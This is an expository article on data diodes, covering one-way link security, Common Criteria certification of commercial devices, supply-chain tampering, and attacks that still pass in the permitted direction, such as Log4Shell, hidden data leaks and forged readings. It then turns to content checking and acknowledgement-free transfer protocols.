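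2. The installed device matches its design, and nobody has altered or replaced it.
3. The two sides have no other connection, whether through a cable, a radio, shared equipment or a person carrying data.
4. The device points in the direction that protects what its owner cares about.

If the device is sound and unaltered, nothing can return through the link. The owner must also rule out every other route before concluding that nothing returns at all. Stevens noted that an outbound diode protects the sending network only against attacks through the diode, not through the network's other connections. Stevens also advised guarding the device physically so that nobody could rewire or bypass it.

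The test bench that Story and den Besten used shows how easily another route can appear. A data diode joined their two computers, but so did an ordinary Ethernet cable, which let the sender control the receiver during experiments, and both computers were also on the campus network. This setup was reasonable for measuring lost packets, but if the receiving computer had held a secret, it could have sent it back over the cable, bypassing the diode.

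The security arguments for a data diode and for a cipher are both conditional, but the conditions are of different kinds. Cryptographers prove that a cipher is secure if a certain problem is hard. That condition is a claim about what every possible attacker can work out, so a cleverer attacker can show that it is false just by thinking. The diode is secure if the fibre has no light source at its far end, which is a claim about a physical object that an attacker cannot change by thinking.

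A diode's advantage over a firewall is one of degree. "This program has no bugs" is also a claim about an object, and it is true or false whoever is attacking. Rushby stresses that noninterference is a policy that does not require a particular mechanism, so in principle software could satisfy it too. A program with a complete proof of noninterference, running on a processor that behaved exactly as the proof assumed, would also give a guarantee that did not depend on the attacker's intelligence. But the diode's guarantee rests on a few conditions that are mostly visible, whereas a firewall's conditions are spread over a large program, the operating system beneath it and a processor with billions of transistors.

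Intelligence still helps an attacker, but only to find a condition that the owner has overlooked or to make one fail. The attacker might notice a forgotten cable, tamper with a part before delivery or talk an engineer into making a temporary connection. If the owner is 99% sure that every condition holds, the owner can be at least 99% sure that nothing returns. A more capable attacker lowers that figure only by making it more likely that a condition is false.

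### Could a superior mind use unknown physics?

A more exotic objection is that a sufficiently advanced intelligence might know physics that humans don't and use it to signal across a gap that looks empty to us.

Quantum mechanics offers no way around this. *An intuitive proof of the data processing inequality* (Beaudry and Renner, 2011) proves the inequality for quantum systems as well, where it means that nobody can increase the information in a system by operating on that system alone. Entangled particles give correlated results even when they are far apart, but nothing anyone does to one particle changes the probability of any result for the other. Physicists call this the no-signalling principle, which is the same condition as P(*a* | *b*) = P(*a*).

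The inequality is mathematics, so new physics could not refute it either. New physics could instead make one of the conditions false, by giving the receiving side some influence over the sending side that nobody had allowed for. This can't be ruled out with certainty, but it seems very unlikely to help an attacker who controls only software. The attacker would have to produce the new effect by switching ordinary transistors at ordinary voltages, and then detect it with ordinary equipment at the other end. Physicists and engineers have studied matter under those conditions more thoroughly than under almost any others, and an effect strong enough to carry a message would probably have turned up already as unexplained noise. Such an effect would also defeat an air gap, so it would not be a reason to prefer an air gap to a diode.

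A more realistic worry is that an attacker could use known physics in a way nobody had considered. LEDs could detect light long before most engineers treated the indicator lamps on their equipment as possible receivers. A more intelligent attacker would presumably be better than we are at spotting such possibilities, and nobody can list in advance what it would find. The sensible response is to use fewer parts and keep the two sides' equipment further apart, which leaves fewer physical effects to exploit.

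Even so, familiar mistakes deserve far more attention than undiscovered physics. A swapped detector or a forgotten second cable would be enough to give an attacker a return path.

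## How can anyone check that a device is truly one-way?

The argument for a data diode's security holds for a particular device only if that device matches its design. A buyer cannot tell from ordinary use whether it does, because a diode with a hidden return path still carries data forwards correctly.

The owner could connect a computer to the receiving side, try to send something back and confirm that nothing arrives. This test would catch a fibre plugged into the wrong port, but it would miss a return path built to stay silent until it received a secret pattern, since nobody can try every pattern. Looking inside the device is more informative, because the owner can search for parts that could carry a signal backwards. Owners who can't do this themselves have to rely on someone else's inspection.

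### A diode in a mint tin

Jones and Bowersox, in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, describe an outbound diode they designed in 2006 so that the public could check it. The diode connects the computer that adds up votes to the server that publishes the results. Many election officials said their counting computers had no public network connection, which was hard to believe when current results kept appearing online. Carrying results across on a thumb drive was also unsafe, because the drive could bring an infection back. Paper and recordable CDs were safe, but Jones and Bowersox expected many election offices to find them tedious and cheat.

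Jones and Bowersox needed a link that election observers could check, and those observers might know almost nothing about electronics. This ruled out most ordinary connections. USB and Ethernet exchange signals in both directions at a low level even when the data flows one way. They rejected fibre optics because nobody can tell which way data travels through a fibre-optic device without taking it apart. They chose the RS-232 serial port, an old and simple connection that sends one bit at a time.

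The prototype has fewer than 20 components, none of them a chip, and fits in a mint tin. In the sending half, one red LED lights up when the voltage on the data wire is positive and another when it is negative. Two phototransistors, light sensors that also amplify, face the LEDs and turn the light back into voltages. The two halves have no electrical connection, and each normally draws power from the computer on its own side.

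An observer can open the tin while it is running and watch the LEDs flicker. *RS-232 Data Diode* (Jones, 2006), a draft manual for the device, explains that the circuit board has wiring on only one side, so holding it up to a bright light should reveal any wires hidden inside it. Opening the tin may corrupt some data, but the counting computer repeats the results continuously, so the receiver eventually gets them all.

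Data could cross the gap by radio as well as by light, because a wire can act as an antenna. Jones therefore specifies shielded cables, and recommends ferrite beads to stop the shields from acting as antennas. On the board, a loop of wire joined to the shield runs beside the longest conductors. These precautions make radio signalling harder but do not rule it out. The manual also gives the option of a sending-side cable with only two conductors inside the shield, because spare wires could carry covert data.

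Jones and Bowersox also rejected data pumps, which send data one way but return a trickle of acknowledgements, because even one returning bit could mean "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now". Malicious software already inside the counting computer could contain the whole plan and need only that bit to start, so limiting the return path to one bit would not limit the damage.

The observers were supposed to check the data as well as the device. The counting computer sends plain text, with one line for each candidate in each precinct, and observers can point their own receiver at the LEDs to read along without being able to interfere. Each line ends with a checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors. The formula is

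cᵢ = (5cᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ) mod 2¹⁶

where c₀ = 0 and mᵢ is the code number of the *i*th character. "Hi", whose characters have codes 72 and 105, gives 5 × 72 + 105 = 465. Jones and Bowersox preferred this to the standard error-detection codes because they thought a typical undergraduate could not follow those. They also fixed the format of each line, since a corrupt counting computer could otherwise hide a cryptographic key in the spacing.

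This openness makes the link slow. The prototype worked reliably under indoor lighting at 9,600 bits per second, or about 960 characters per second. That is enough for roughly 15 lines of results per second, but a one-gigabyte file would take twelve days.

Even this device is not quite as easy to check as its designers wanted. They had planned to use cadmium-sulphide photocells, which look nothing like LEDs, but the ones they tried handled only a few bits per second. They used phototransistors instead, which come in the same packages as LEDs. An observer with a battery could tell a genuine phototransistor from an LED, but might not detect a counterfeit part made to pass that test. The observer can also vouch for the tin only at the time of inspection, so somebody has to guard it afterwards.

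### What a certificate measures

Faster commercial diodes are much harder for an untrained observer to check. Jones complained that checking Owl's product was "not at all trivial" and that Tenix's product, despite its very high certification, was "an opaque device, forcing the user to trust the certifying agency".

These certificates usually follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, which defines the product, the threats it should counter and the assumptions it depends on. An approved laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a national certification scheme oversees the work and issues the certificate. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, "functionally tested", through EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested".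 A plus sign after the level means the evaluation included requirements beyond the standard package for that level.

A higher level means a more thorough examination of the maker's claims, but not necessarily a stronger product. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, from the Dutch company Fox Crypto, has held certificates at two levels. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification Report for Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode* (2020) covers the 1-gigabit and 10-gigabit versions at EAL4+. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, reports that the same two versions met EAL7+ in the Netherlands. The only changes Ton lists since earlier evaluations are new documents and some replacement parts that don't affect security.

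EAL7 requires a formal model of the product's security policy. Writing one for an operating system would be a huge task, but the model for a diode is short. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) defines two parties, Upstream (the sending side) and Downstream (the receiving side), and lets information flow from Upstream to Downstream but not back. The device has no software, memory or settings, so nobody can reconfigure it to allow the reverse flow. The remaining task is to show that the physical device blocks that flow.

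The evaluators needed instruments for this. According to Ton, they spent ten days on perturbation attacks, which disturb a device to make it misbehave. Ton mentions a receiver at the downstream end whose electrical output is not connected to anything. That suggests an ordinary two-way module with half of it unused, although van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh write that the downstream port cannot turn light into an electrical signal at all. A signal from that receiver might have leaked through the power supply, so the evaluators measured how much it would weaken on the way there. They concluded that no signal from the receiving network could reach the device's other connections.

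So someone has measured reverse leakage in at least one commercial diode, even if makers do not print such figures on their data sheets. But the details are in a confidential technical report, so buyers see only the verdict.

In an earlier test for the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the laboratory varied the power going into the box and found that the internal converter supplied either 3.3 volts or nothing. An attacker who tampered with the incoming power would therefore struggle to push the optical parts outside their normal operating range.

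These certificates expire. Singapore's ran until March 2025, and the Dutch one runs until September 2028, according to sec-certs' *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, an entry in a certificate database. BSI (2026), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, certified the Arbit diode at EAL7+ until February 2031. Although a diode's protection is not supposed to weaken as attackers improve, its evaluation can become outdated. The evaluators in the Singapore case looked for weaknesses using the attack techniques their laboratory knew, and both the Singapore and Dutch reports advise owners to plan a reassessment because techniques evolve. A cleverer attacker might find that a certified device never met the conditions for the guarantee.

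The Fox diode's evaluation also calls for some caution, because Fox Crypto sponsored it, as is normal under the Common Criteria, and the same laboratory, Riscure, examined the product in 2018, 2020 and 2023. Governments also do not fully rely on each other's evaluations. TrustCB's *Certificate* for the Fox diode is generally recognized internationally only for components up to EAL2, so confidence in the more demanding work above that level depends on trusting the Dutch scheme.

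### What the laboratory takes for granted

Makers choose which parts of a product the laboratory examines. In *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode*, Fernández Otero (2024) calls the evaluated part a software component but also includes the send-only and receive-only optical modules. Data therefore flows one way because the hardware for sending it back is missing, as in the Fox diode. The evaluated software prepares data for the crossing and reassembles it on the other side.

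| | Fort Fox diode | OPSWAT NetWall |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | EAL7+ | EAL4+ |
| Evaluated | One hardware box without software | Sending and receiving software, one-way optical modules |
| Left out | Servers and software on either side | Settings pages, configuration database, protocol software, network cards, fibre cable |
| Assumed about the network | No other link between the two sides, except more Fox diodes pointing the same way | No other link between the two sides |
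| Assumed about the site | Secure enough for the stricter side; receiving side cannot control the power | Controlled access; administrators are not malicious |

The Fox diode needs the assumption about power because its single box connects to both networks, so someone on the receiving side could signal to the sender by switching it off and on, as with Stevens's extra transceiver. NetWall avoids this problem by having a separate power supply for each half. Sec-certs' *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE v1.00* records that the Arbit diode's 2021 certification also relied on assumptions about power, the physical site and the integrator.

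A laboratory cannot test any of these assumptions because it never sees the customer's building. Ton twice describes the Fox diode as "critically dependent" on its operational environment. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh write that any deviation from the procedures in the installation manual invalidates their security claims. An EAL7+ certificate therefore gives a buyer a good deal of information about the device, but it cannot rule out a forgotten second cable beside it.

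Buyers also need to read how the product counters each threat. Fernández Otero lists the threat that someone on the sending network will compromise a machine on the receiving network. Part of the stated defense is that one-way flow "mitigates the majority of attacks", because most attacks need feedback. That may be fair, but it is a far weaker claim than the one about reverse flow, and the same certificate covers both.

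### Diode or gateway?

A product's name is even less reliable than its certificate, because vendors disagree about what "data diode" and "unidirectional gateway" mean. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) presents gateways, which the company sells, as the next generation of data diodes. It warns that some products sold as diodes are not truly one-way, and that some vendors use "gateway" for software with no one-way hardware.

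Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diodes and "Unidirectional Gateways"* makes the reverse claim, that "unidirectional gateway" was coined for products that fail the assurance standards for "true data diodes". This is misleading about the standard, because an assurance level describes an evaluation and does not define a data diode. OPSWAT submitted NetWall for evaluation as gateway software. Owl Cyber Defense also objects that gateways use technology originally designed for two-way communication. Stevens's diode and the $70 version used such technology too, and its origin doesn't matter if the finished link cannot carry a signal back.

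Waterfall Security points out that if the transmitting and receiving circuits share a board, a hidden electrical connection could join them, and an inspector would have trouble ruling it out. The evaluators had a similar concern about the Fox diode's power supply. A diode made of two separate boxes connected only by a fibre is easier to check.

Owl once made a similar argument. *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal* (Menoher, 2013), a paper for the company, recommended splitting a diode into two parts so that each network's staff could manage their own. By 2020 Owl Cyber Defense was promoting a single box containing two diodes, one for each direction, because it was simpler to install.

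### Tampering before delivery

The evaluators of the Fox diode tested samples that the maker gave them. But a customer's unit passes through a factory, a warehouse and a courier's van, and an attacker could alter it anywhere along the way. Such a change would break Stevens's second condition, that nobody has tampered with the receiving side's transceiver.

The layout also affects how easily an attacker could make the link two-way. If the diode is made of two boxes, the attacker would usually have to alter both, adding a light source to the receiving box and a light detector to the sending box. In a one-box diode, a few millimetres of extra wire might be enough. An attacker could also hide a radio in the device, but it would need a second radio on the other network to communicate with.

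The Fox diode's security claims depend on protecting the device during storage and transport as well as in use. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh explain that the manual tells the customer how to accept and identify the delivered device. The company sends the manual separately, over a secure electronic channel, so someone who intercepts the parcel cannot also rewrite the instructions. The diode's evaluation included audits of the development and production sites. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems tests its hardware during production and assembles it in Denmark, which it presents as a reason for European governments to trust it.

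Buying ordinary parts from a shop is a cheaper defence. An attacker who wants to tamper with a $70 diode has to guess which of the many media converters on sale will end up in one. But the buyer gives up certification and has to check the finished device without a laboratory's help.

An owner could also put two diodes from different makers in series, so that a signal would have to get back through both. If each had a 1% chance of containing a hidden return path, and the chances were independent, the chance that both contained one would be 1 in 10,000. An attacker targeting that owner would try to compromise both makers, so the real improvement would be smaller.

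After delivery, parts left open to inspection are also easier to tamper with. Menoher considers external cables the most vulnerable, since anyone in the room can move them, and prefers one-way hardware inside a locked case. A locked case makes sense in a server room whose owner trusts the maker more than the people passing through. It is a problem for election observers, because the people who hold the keys are among those they want to check.

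### A warning from quantum cryptography

Arbit describes its diode as "secured by the laws of physics", a phrase that has also helped to sell quantum key distribution. In this method, two parties agree on a secret key by sending single photons, or particles of light. The sender encodes each bit using one of two settings, and the receiver guesses which setting to measure with. They later compare settings in public and discard the bits for which the settings differed. An eavesdropper also has to guess, and wrong guesses disturb the photons, causing errors the two parties can detect. Physicists have proved the method secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, if the equipment behaves as the proof assumes.

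In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could take control of the detectors in two commercial systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. Both systems kept their detectors at such a high voltage that a single photon set off an avalanche of current. Steady bright light overloaded the circuit and lowered that voltage. The detectors then stopped registering single photons but still responded to pulses above a certain brightness.

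This is enough to steal the key without causing extra errors. The eavesdropper intercepts each photon, measures it and sends the receiver a bright pulse encoding the result. If the receiver has chosen the same measurement setting as the eavesdropper, the whole pulse lands on one detector and registers. If not, the pulse splits between two detectors, and each half is too weak to register. The receiver treats those photons as lost on the way, as many are in normal use.

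The attack used real detectors in a way that the security proof had not covered, which made one of the proof's conditions false. It did not contradict the proof itself or quantum mechanics. A data diode could fail in the same way, since its parts can also do things their designers never intended. For example, an LED can detect light. The makers of the quantum systems were specialists selling security equipment, so a buyer should not assume that a diode is sound just because its maker understands optics.

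But a diode's security depends much less on its parts working correctly. Quantum key distribution works only if delicate detectors respond correctly to whatever light an eavesdropper chooses to send. A diode stays one-way even if its detector responds incorrectly. An attacker who blinds the detector can cause incoming data to be lost or garbled, but still nothing goes back. The one-way property depends on the receiving side having no way to influence the sender, which is easier to establish than that a detector will work correctly under attack.

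Makers of quantum systems responded to the attack by adding safeguards to their detectors. In 2012 physicists proposed a version of the method that stays secure even if the eavesdropper operates the detectors. Diode makers can also reduce the number of parts that users must trust, by removing an unused transmitter or receiver instead of leaving it in the box unconnected.

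## What harm can data do in the permitted direction?

Even if thorough checks show that nothing can return through a diode, it still passes on whatever the sending side puts in, because it cannot distinguish harmless data from a virus. The harm an attacker can do depends on which way the diode points.

### Hostile files behind an inbound diode

Data that comes in through an inbound diode is useless until a program reads it, and the program may have flaws. Bratus describes a typical flaw in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a guide from the US defence research agency DARPA. Some of the bytes in a message give the lengths of its other parts. Suppose a message gives its total length as 100 bytes but the length of one field as 5,000. A carelessly written program sets aside 100 bytes of memory and copies 5,000 into it. The extra bytes overwrite whatever was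 next to that space, and a skilled attacker can sometimes choose them so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

Stevens conceded in 1999 that an attacker might send a program through the diode and somehow get it to run on the secret network, where it could destroy or alter data, or overload the system until nobody could use it. Word documents of the time could also carry viruses written in Word's macro language. Stevens claimed only that such an attack could not break confidentiality, and added that files brought in by any other means carry the same risk.

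That is a fair reply to someone who would otherwise use a USB stick, but it is less convincing if the alternative is to bring in no data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) counts a data diode as a permanent connection, and warns that such a connection into an isolated network is likely to undermine the benefits of the air gap unless other controls accompany it.

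A one-way attack can be very small. In January 2003 the Slammer worm took over database servers around the world, each with a single packet of about 400 bytes. It used UDP, a protocol that needs no replies and is the usual choice for data diodes for that reason. A diode that passed every packet would have let Slammer in. Stevens recommended a filter that drops any packet not addressed to the diode's own software. This would have stopped Slammer, but not an attack that exploits a flaw in that software.

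### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is a useful test case because a diode stops one step of the attack. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. If a log entry contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j replaced the expression with a value that it looked up, sometimes on another computer. CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency and its allies, explains that Log4j did nothing to protect against lookups on a computer the attacker controlled. In outline, the attack went like this:

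1. The attacker sent a server some text containing a lookup expression, for example in place of a username.
2. The server wrote the text to its log.
3. Log4j found the expression, and the server contacted the attacker's computer to look up the value.
4. The reply led the server to fetch the attacker's code.
5. The server ran the code, which gave the attacker full control.

If the server is behind an inbound diode, the first two steps work as before, but at the third step the server's request can't reach the attacker's computer, so the code never arrives. This arrangement is realistic. Westmacott suggested diodes for computers that collect logs, and *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on connecting industrial systems, suggests them for bringing logs into an isolated monitoring network.

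CISA advised organisations to block three kinds of outgoing request that such attacks could use. It noted that one kind might be hard to spot without a firewall that inspects traffic content. A diode blocks every kind of outgoing request, including any the defenders have not thought of. The diode would not help if the attacker already controlled a machine inside the protected network, because the lookup could go to that machine instead.

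Six days later, another flaw in Log4j became public. Lederfein (2021), in *CVE-2021-45105*, explains that this attack also starts with hostile text in a log entry, but can use lookups that do not rely on the feature behind Log4Shell. The text contains an expression that refers to itself, and Log4j keeps trying to expand it until the program runs out of working space and crashes. The flaw affected only certain unusual configurations, but in those the whole attack took place inside the server. A diode would deliver the text and could not prevent the crash. If the server was collecting security logs, it would stop recording, which could help hide an attacker's activity elsewhere on the network.

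### Attacking without feedback

Intruders normally work step by step. They probe a computer to find out what it runs, try an exploit, see whether it worked, fetch more tools and look around. An attacker outside an inbound diode has to do all this blind. The attacker does not know which version of a program is reading the files, cannot tell a success from a failure and cannot steer any malware that gets in. (An attack with visible effects, such as a power cut, is an exception.)

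An inbound diode makes some flaws almost worthless to an attacker. Heartbleed, which Bratus cites as an example, made servers copy unrelated data from their memory into outgoing messages, and the diode would stop those messages from leaving.

Other exploits need a reply partway through. Operating systems usually load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker may have to extract an address from the target before building the rest of the attack around it. Without a reply, the attacker has to guess. Suppose each guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and the program restarts with a new arrangement after each wrong one. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

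1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

So guessing can work, but only if nobody investigates a program that keeps crashing.

A more sophisticated exploit can avoid guessing by computing what it needs on the device it attacks. Story notes in *Defending Messaging Apps Against Spyware Using Data Diodes* that some exploits sent through messaging apps take over a phone without its owner opening anything. In 2021, Google's security researchers analyzed one made by the spyware company NSO Group. It used a flaw in the iPhone's image-reading software to build a small simulated computer out of tens of thousands of simple image operations. The simulated computer searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic for the next stage of the attack without outside help.

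If the protected network uses products that anyone can buy, attackers can also set up a copy and practise until the attack works first time. Lack of feedback is therefore a serious obstacle to an ordinary criminal but a smaller one to a well-resourced intelligence agency, and it will shrink further as AI makes exploits easier to write. This obstacle is a useful side effect of the diode but isn't part of its guarantee.

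Some attacks, such as wiping disks with malware, need little or no feedback. Even a ransom attack could work, since the victim could pay by another route and the attacker could send the unlocking key in through the diode. The attacker could not, however, carry out the common extra threat to publish stolen files unless the files had another way out.

### Leaks through an outbound diode

Hostile files cannot enter through an outbound diode, but they might get in another way, perhaps on a contractor's laptop. Once malware is inside, the diode gives it a fast way to send data out. Stevens pointed out that the sending side alone decides what goes through a diode. Outsiders therefore cannot request anything, but malware that controls the sending computer can transmit any file it can read.

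Story reports that free software from a laboratory at Clark University sends data reliably through a home-made diode at over 40 megabytes per second. At that speed, one terabyte takes

10¹² bytes ÷ (40 × 10⁶ bytes per second) = 25,000 seconds

or about seven hours. The malware's author cannot send it new orders through the diode, so the author has to decide in advance what it should look for. With seven hours per terabyte, it may be simpler to take everything. The attacker also has to collect the data on the receiving side, but that is often an ordinary office network and much easier to break into.

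A slower link protects only against the theft of large amounts of data. The diode that Jones and Bowersox built for election results sends 9,600 bits per second, so it would take about 33 years to send a terabyte, but it could send a 256-bit encryption key in a thirtieth of a second.

A terabyte of unexpected traffic would be conspicuous on a link that normally carries temperature readings, so a more careful attacker would hide the stolen data inside permitted messages. Jones and Bowersox worried about this because their election results were in a format similar to XML, a common way of labelling data in plain text. XML lets a program write the same thing in many ways. Each line of their results has three labelled values, for the precinct, the candidate and the number of votes. Under the ordinary rules of XML, these can come in any of six orders, and each value can be in single or double quotation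 marks. That makes 6 × 2³ = 48 ways to write a line without changing its meaning, so the choice among them can carry log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 hidden bits. A corrupt counting computer could therefore leak a 256-bit key in 46 lines of accurate results, which would take about three seconds.

This is why Jones and Bowersox fixed the format of each line. They found XML's official fixed format inadequate, partly because it did not control the blank space outside the labels. A program can also hide data in the pauses between characters. Jones and Bowersox considered this a mild threat, because most operating systems make such pauses hard to control and measure, but still wanted auditors to look for any code that varied the timing.

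A program can hide data in the values it sends even when their format is fixed. For example, a plant might report 1,000 temperatures every second to two decimal places when only the whole degrees matter. The last two digits of each reading can hold log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so malware that replaced them could send out about 72 megabytes a day. The change would be hard to notice if the data were encrypted, because encrypted data looks random, as do the last digits of a real sensor reading. Rounding every reading to a whole degree would close this channel, if done somewhere the malware could not reach.

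The Australian Cyber Security Centre says there are "effectively unlimited methods" for hiding data in other data. It accepts that when a system handles complex types of data, filters can reduce the rate of a hidden leak but are unlikely to stop it entirely. Searching outgoing files for forbidden words will catch careless staff but not someone who is deliberately hiding a message.

### False readings

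An outbound diode guarantees the integrity of the machines that send the data, but not of the copies that arrive on the other side. This is a problem for a manager who relies on those copies.

Suppose an attacker controls the office computers that display readings from a turbine. The attacker cannot send the turbine a command, but could make an overheating turbine look normal on the screens, so that nobody in the office raises the alarm. The attacker could also make a healthy turbine appear to be overheating, and a worried manager might then phone the control room and have the turbine shut down. Control-room staff can guard against this by checking their own instruments before they act. If the attacker has instead reached the protected network by another route and falsified the readings at their source, the staff would need a separate sensor to detect it.

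The NCSC suggests that a plant under threat might cut its other connections but keep sending readings out through a diode. It adds that staff may then need extra monitoring to confirm that the readings are within the expected range. A range check would reject a temperature of 9,000 degrees but accept false readings within the range, such as a recording of yesterday's temperatures.

A forged report sent through an inbound diode can similarly mislead the people who receive it, such as intelligence analysts. The report may contain no malicious code, so even a perfect virus scanner would let it through.

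The table below adds these attacks to Westmacott's comparison of the two orientations. "Guaranteed" means protected against attacks through the diode itself, assuming the device is sound. "Untouched" means the diode provides no guarantee either way.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound diode | Guaranteed: no secrets can return through the link | Untouched: hostile files can alter data and programs, and forged reports can mislead people | Untouched: hostile files can crash or wipe computers, and heavy traffic can overload them |
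| Outbound diode | Untouched: malware inside can send out anything it can read | Guaranteed for the sending network, but not for the copies that other people see | Guaranteed for the sending network, but not for the delivery of its data |

### Checking the data

Defenders of data diodes reply that nobody should rely on one alone. The NCSC agrees, saying that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), written for organisations whose attackers can obtain and combine zero-days, rejects the idea that a single box can eliminate the risk between two networks. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency now recommends a series of steps that build confidence in data as it moves towards the more trusted network.

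The simplest step is to accept fewer kinds of data. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires government bodies to keep all programs, and documents with active content such as macros, out of classified networks. For industrial systems, the NCSC recommends simple formats and a schema, a precise description of what a valid message looks like. The receiver accepts only messages that fit the schema. This is safer than looking for known attacks, because that search would miss a new one. The receiver must also check anything encoded inside a message, since a field of scrambled-looking text may have the right length and still decode into something hostile.

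The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends converting documents. A program takes the file apart, keeps the information people need and builds a new file in a different format. For example, converting a Word document into plain pictures of its pages keeps the text readable but removes any macros. Conversion can destroy hostile content that nobody has recognised as hostile, which a virus scanner cannot do.

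Bratus warns against searching a file for dangerous sequences and removing or changing them. Attackers often find ways around this, and sometimes the change turns a harmless input into a harmful one. For example, a filter that deletes "run" once from "rrunun" leaves "run". Bratus argues that the validity of a complex message usually depends on the whole message, so a program cannot establish it by correcting a few suspicious bytes.

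Digital signatures, which show who approved a message, also give only limited protection. A receiving program has to take a message apart to find the signature, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in that step before the program checks the signature. Signatures also fail if the attacker controls the computer that signs the messages.

All these checks share a weakness because software normally carries them out. A converter has to read the hostile file before it can make a safe one, so an attacker can aim the exploit at the converter. If the converter is on the sending side, an attacker who takes it over can send anything through the diode. If it is on the receiving side, the attacker is already inside the protected network. Stevens accepted in 1999 that virus checkers gave much less assurance than the one-way hardware, and the same is true of modern converters.

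The NCSC therefore does not consider a diode followed by software that makes the data safe to be adequate protection between networks of different trust. It expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted data first. In such a design, a converter on the sending side turns each file into a very simple format, and a separate circuit blocks any message that breaks the rules of that format. An attacker who takes over the converter can still send false or unwanted data, but only in messages that pass this check. *Data Diodes and Semantic Checking at Secure Boundaries*, a paper from Isode, which sells message filters, describes a commercial inbound diode that works this way. The diode checks only the form of the data, so something else has to check whether the content makes sense.

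How much protection this gives depends on the format. If a message is just a four-digit temperature, there are only 10,000 possible messages, and an engineer can test the program that reads them on every one, provided it keeps no memory of earlier messages. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to test. But if every picture is the same size, the program just copies a million pixels to the screen and the message needs no length fields, so the mismatch that Bratus describes cannot occur.

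For more complicated formats, Bratus recommends that developers write a complete machine-readable description of valid data and use it to generate the reading program automatically, with proof that the program makes every check in the description. This is much better than writing the program by hand, although the description could still omit something important. DARPA has funded several tools for this.

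If the data is simple and the reader is small enough, the receiving side's protection against takeover can come close to the guarantee the diode gives in the other direction. It would rest on a few facts about the equipment that no attacker could change, however clever. But users often want spreadsheets with working formulas, searchable documents and video. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that more complex data makes it harder to be confident in the checks and increases the risk of letting in malware or letting out secrets. An organisation that insists on such files relies on its programmers to find the flaws before an attacker does.

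## What happens when the two sides need a return path?

Most network software is designed to receive replies. Operators also want to know that their data has arrived, and engineers want to repair distant machines without travelling to them. These needs put pressure on the owners of data diodes to allow some return traffic. Software can work around the missing replies without weakening the diode, but the other solutions give up at least part of the one-way guarantee.

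### Sending without acknowledgements

TCP, the protocol behind most email and much of the web, starts with a three-message handshake between two computers. The sender then resends any data that the receiver doesn't acknowledge. The handshake can't finish across a diode, so the connection fails before the sender has sent any data.

*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes how unidirectional gateways avoid this problem. On the sending side, a proxy (a program that stands in for another computer) returns the greeting and acknowledgements the sender needs, then passes the data through the diode in a form that needs no reply. Another proxy on the receiving side opens an ordinary connection to the real destination and delivers the data.

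However, the sender's acknowledgement now comes from the proxy next to it, so if the data is lost after that, the sender may already have deleted its own copy. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* lists this among the weaknesses of diodes, since the sender cannot tell whether data arrived and some may be lost without anyone noticing.

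Story and den Besten measured how often this happens. For each program and setting, they sent 125 megabytes of random data through their diode 10,000 times and checked whether it arrived intact. In their baseline tests on Linux, 99.99% of packet loss occurred because the receiving program was too slow; the fibre itself was hardly ever the cause. Arriving packets wait in a small area of memory called a buffer, and when it is full the computer discards further packets. Over an ordinary TCP connection, the receiver would have signalled the sender to slow down.

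Netcat, a simple tool included with many Linux systems, has no protection against data loss, and 93.89% of its transfers succeeded. If failures are independent, a file ten times as large would arrive intact about 53% of the time (0.9389¹⁰).

The obvious remedy is repetition. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends each group of 100 packets twice. Error-correcting codes can do the same job with less extra data. Suppose the sender follows packets A, B and C with a fourth packet

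D = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

where ⊕ is the same bit-by-bit addition that a one-time pad uses. If B goes missing, the receiver can recover it by calculating A ⊕ C ⊕ D. One extra packet therefore protects all three, while repetition would need three extra packets. Stronger codes can replace more losses. With the best setting that Story and den Besten found for a program called UDPcast, each batch of 128 packets had 32 spares, and any 128 of the 160 were enough to rebuild the batch.

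| Program | Extra data | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s, including a 1 s wait at the end |
| UDPcast | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, with a speed limit | 25% | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | 100% (everything sent twice) | 100% | 2.35 s |

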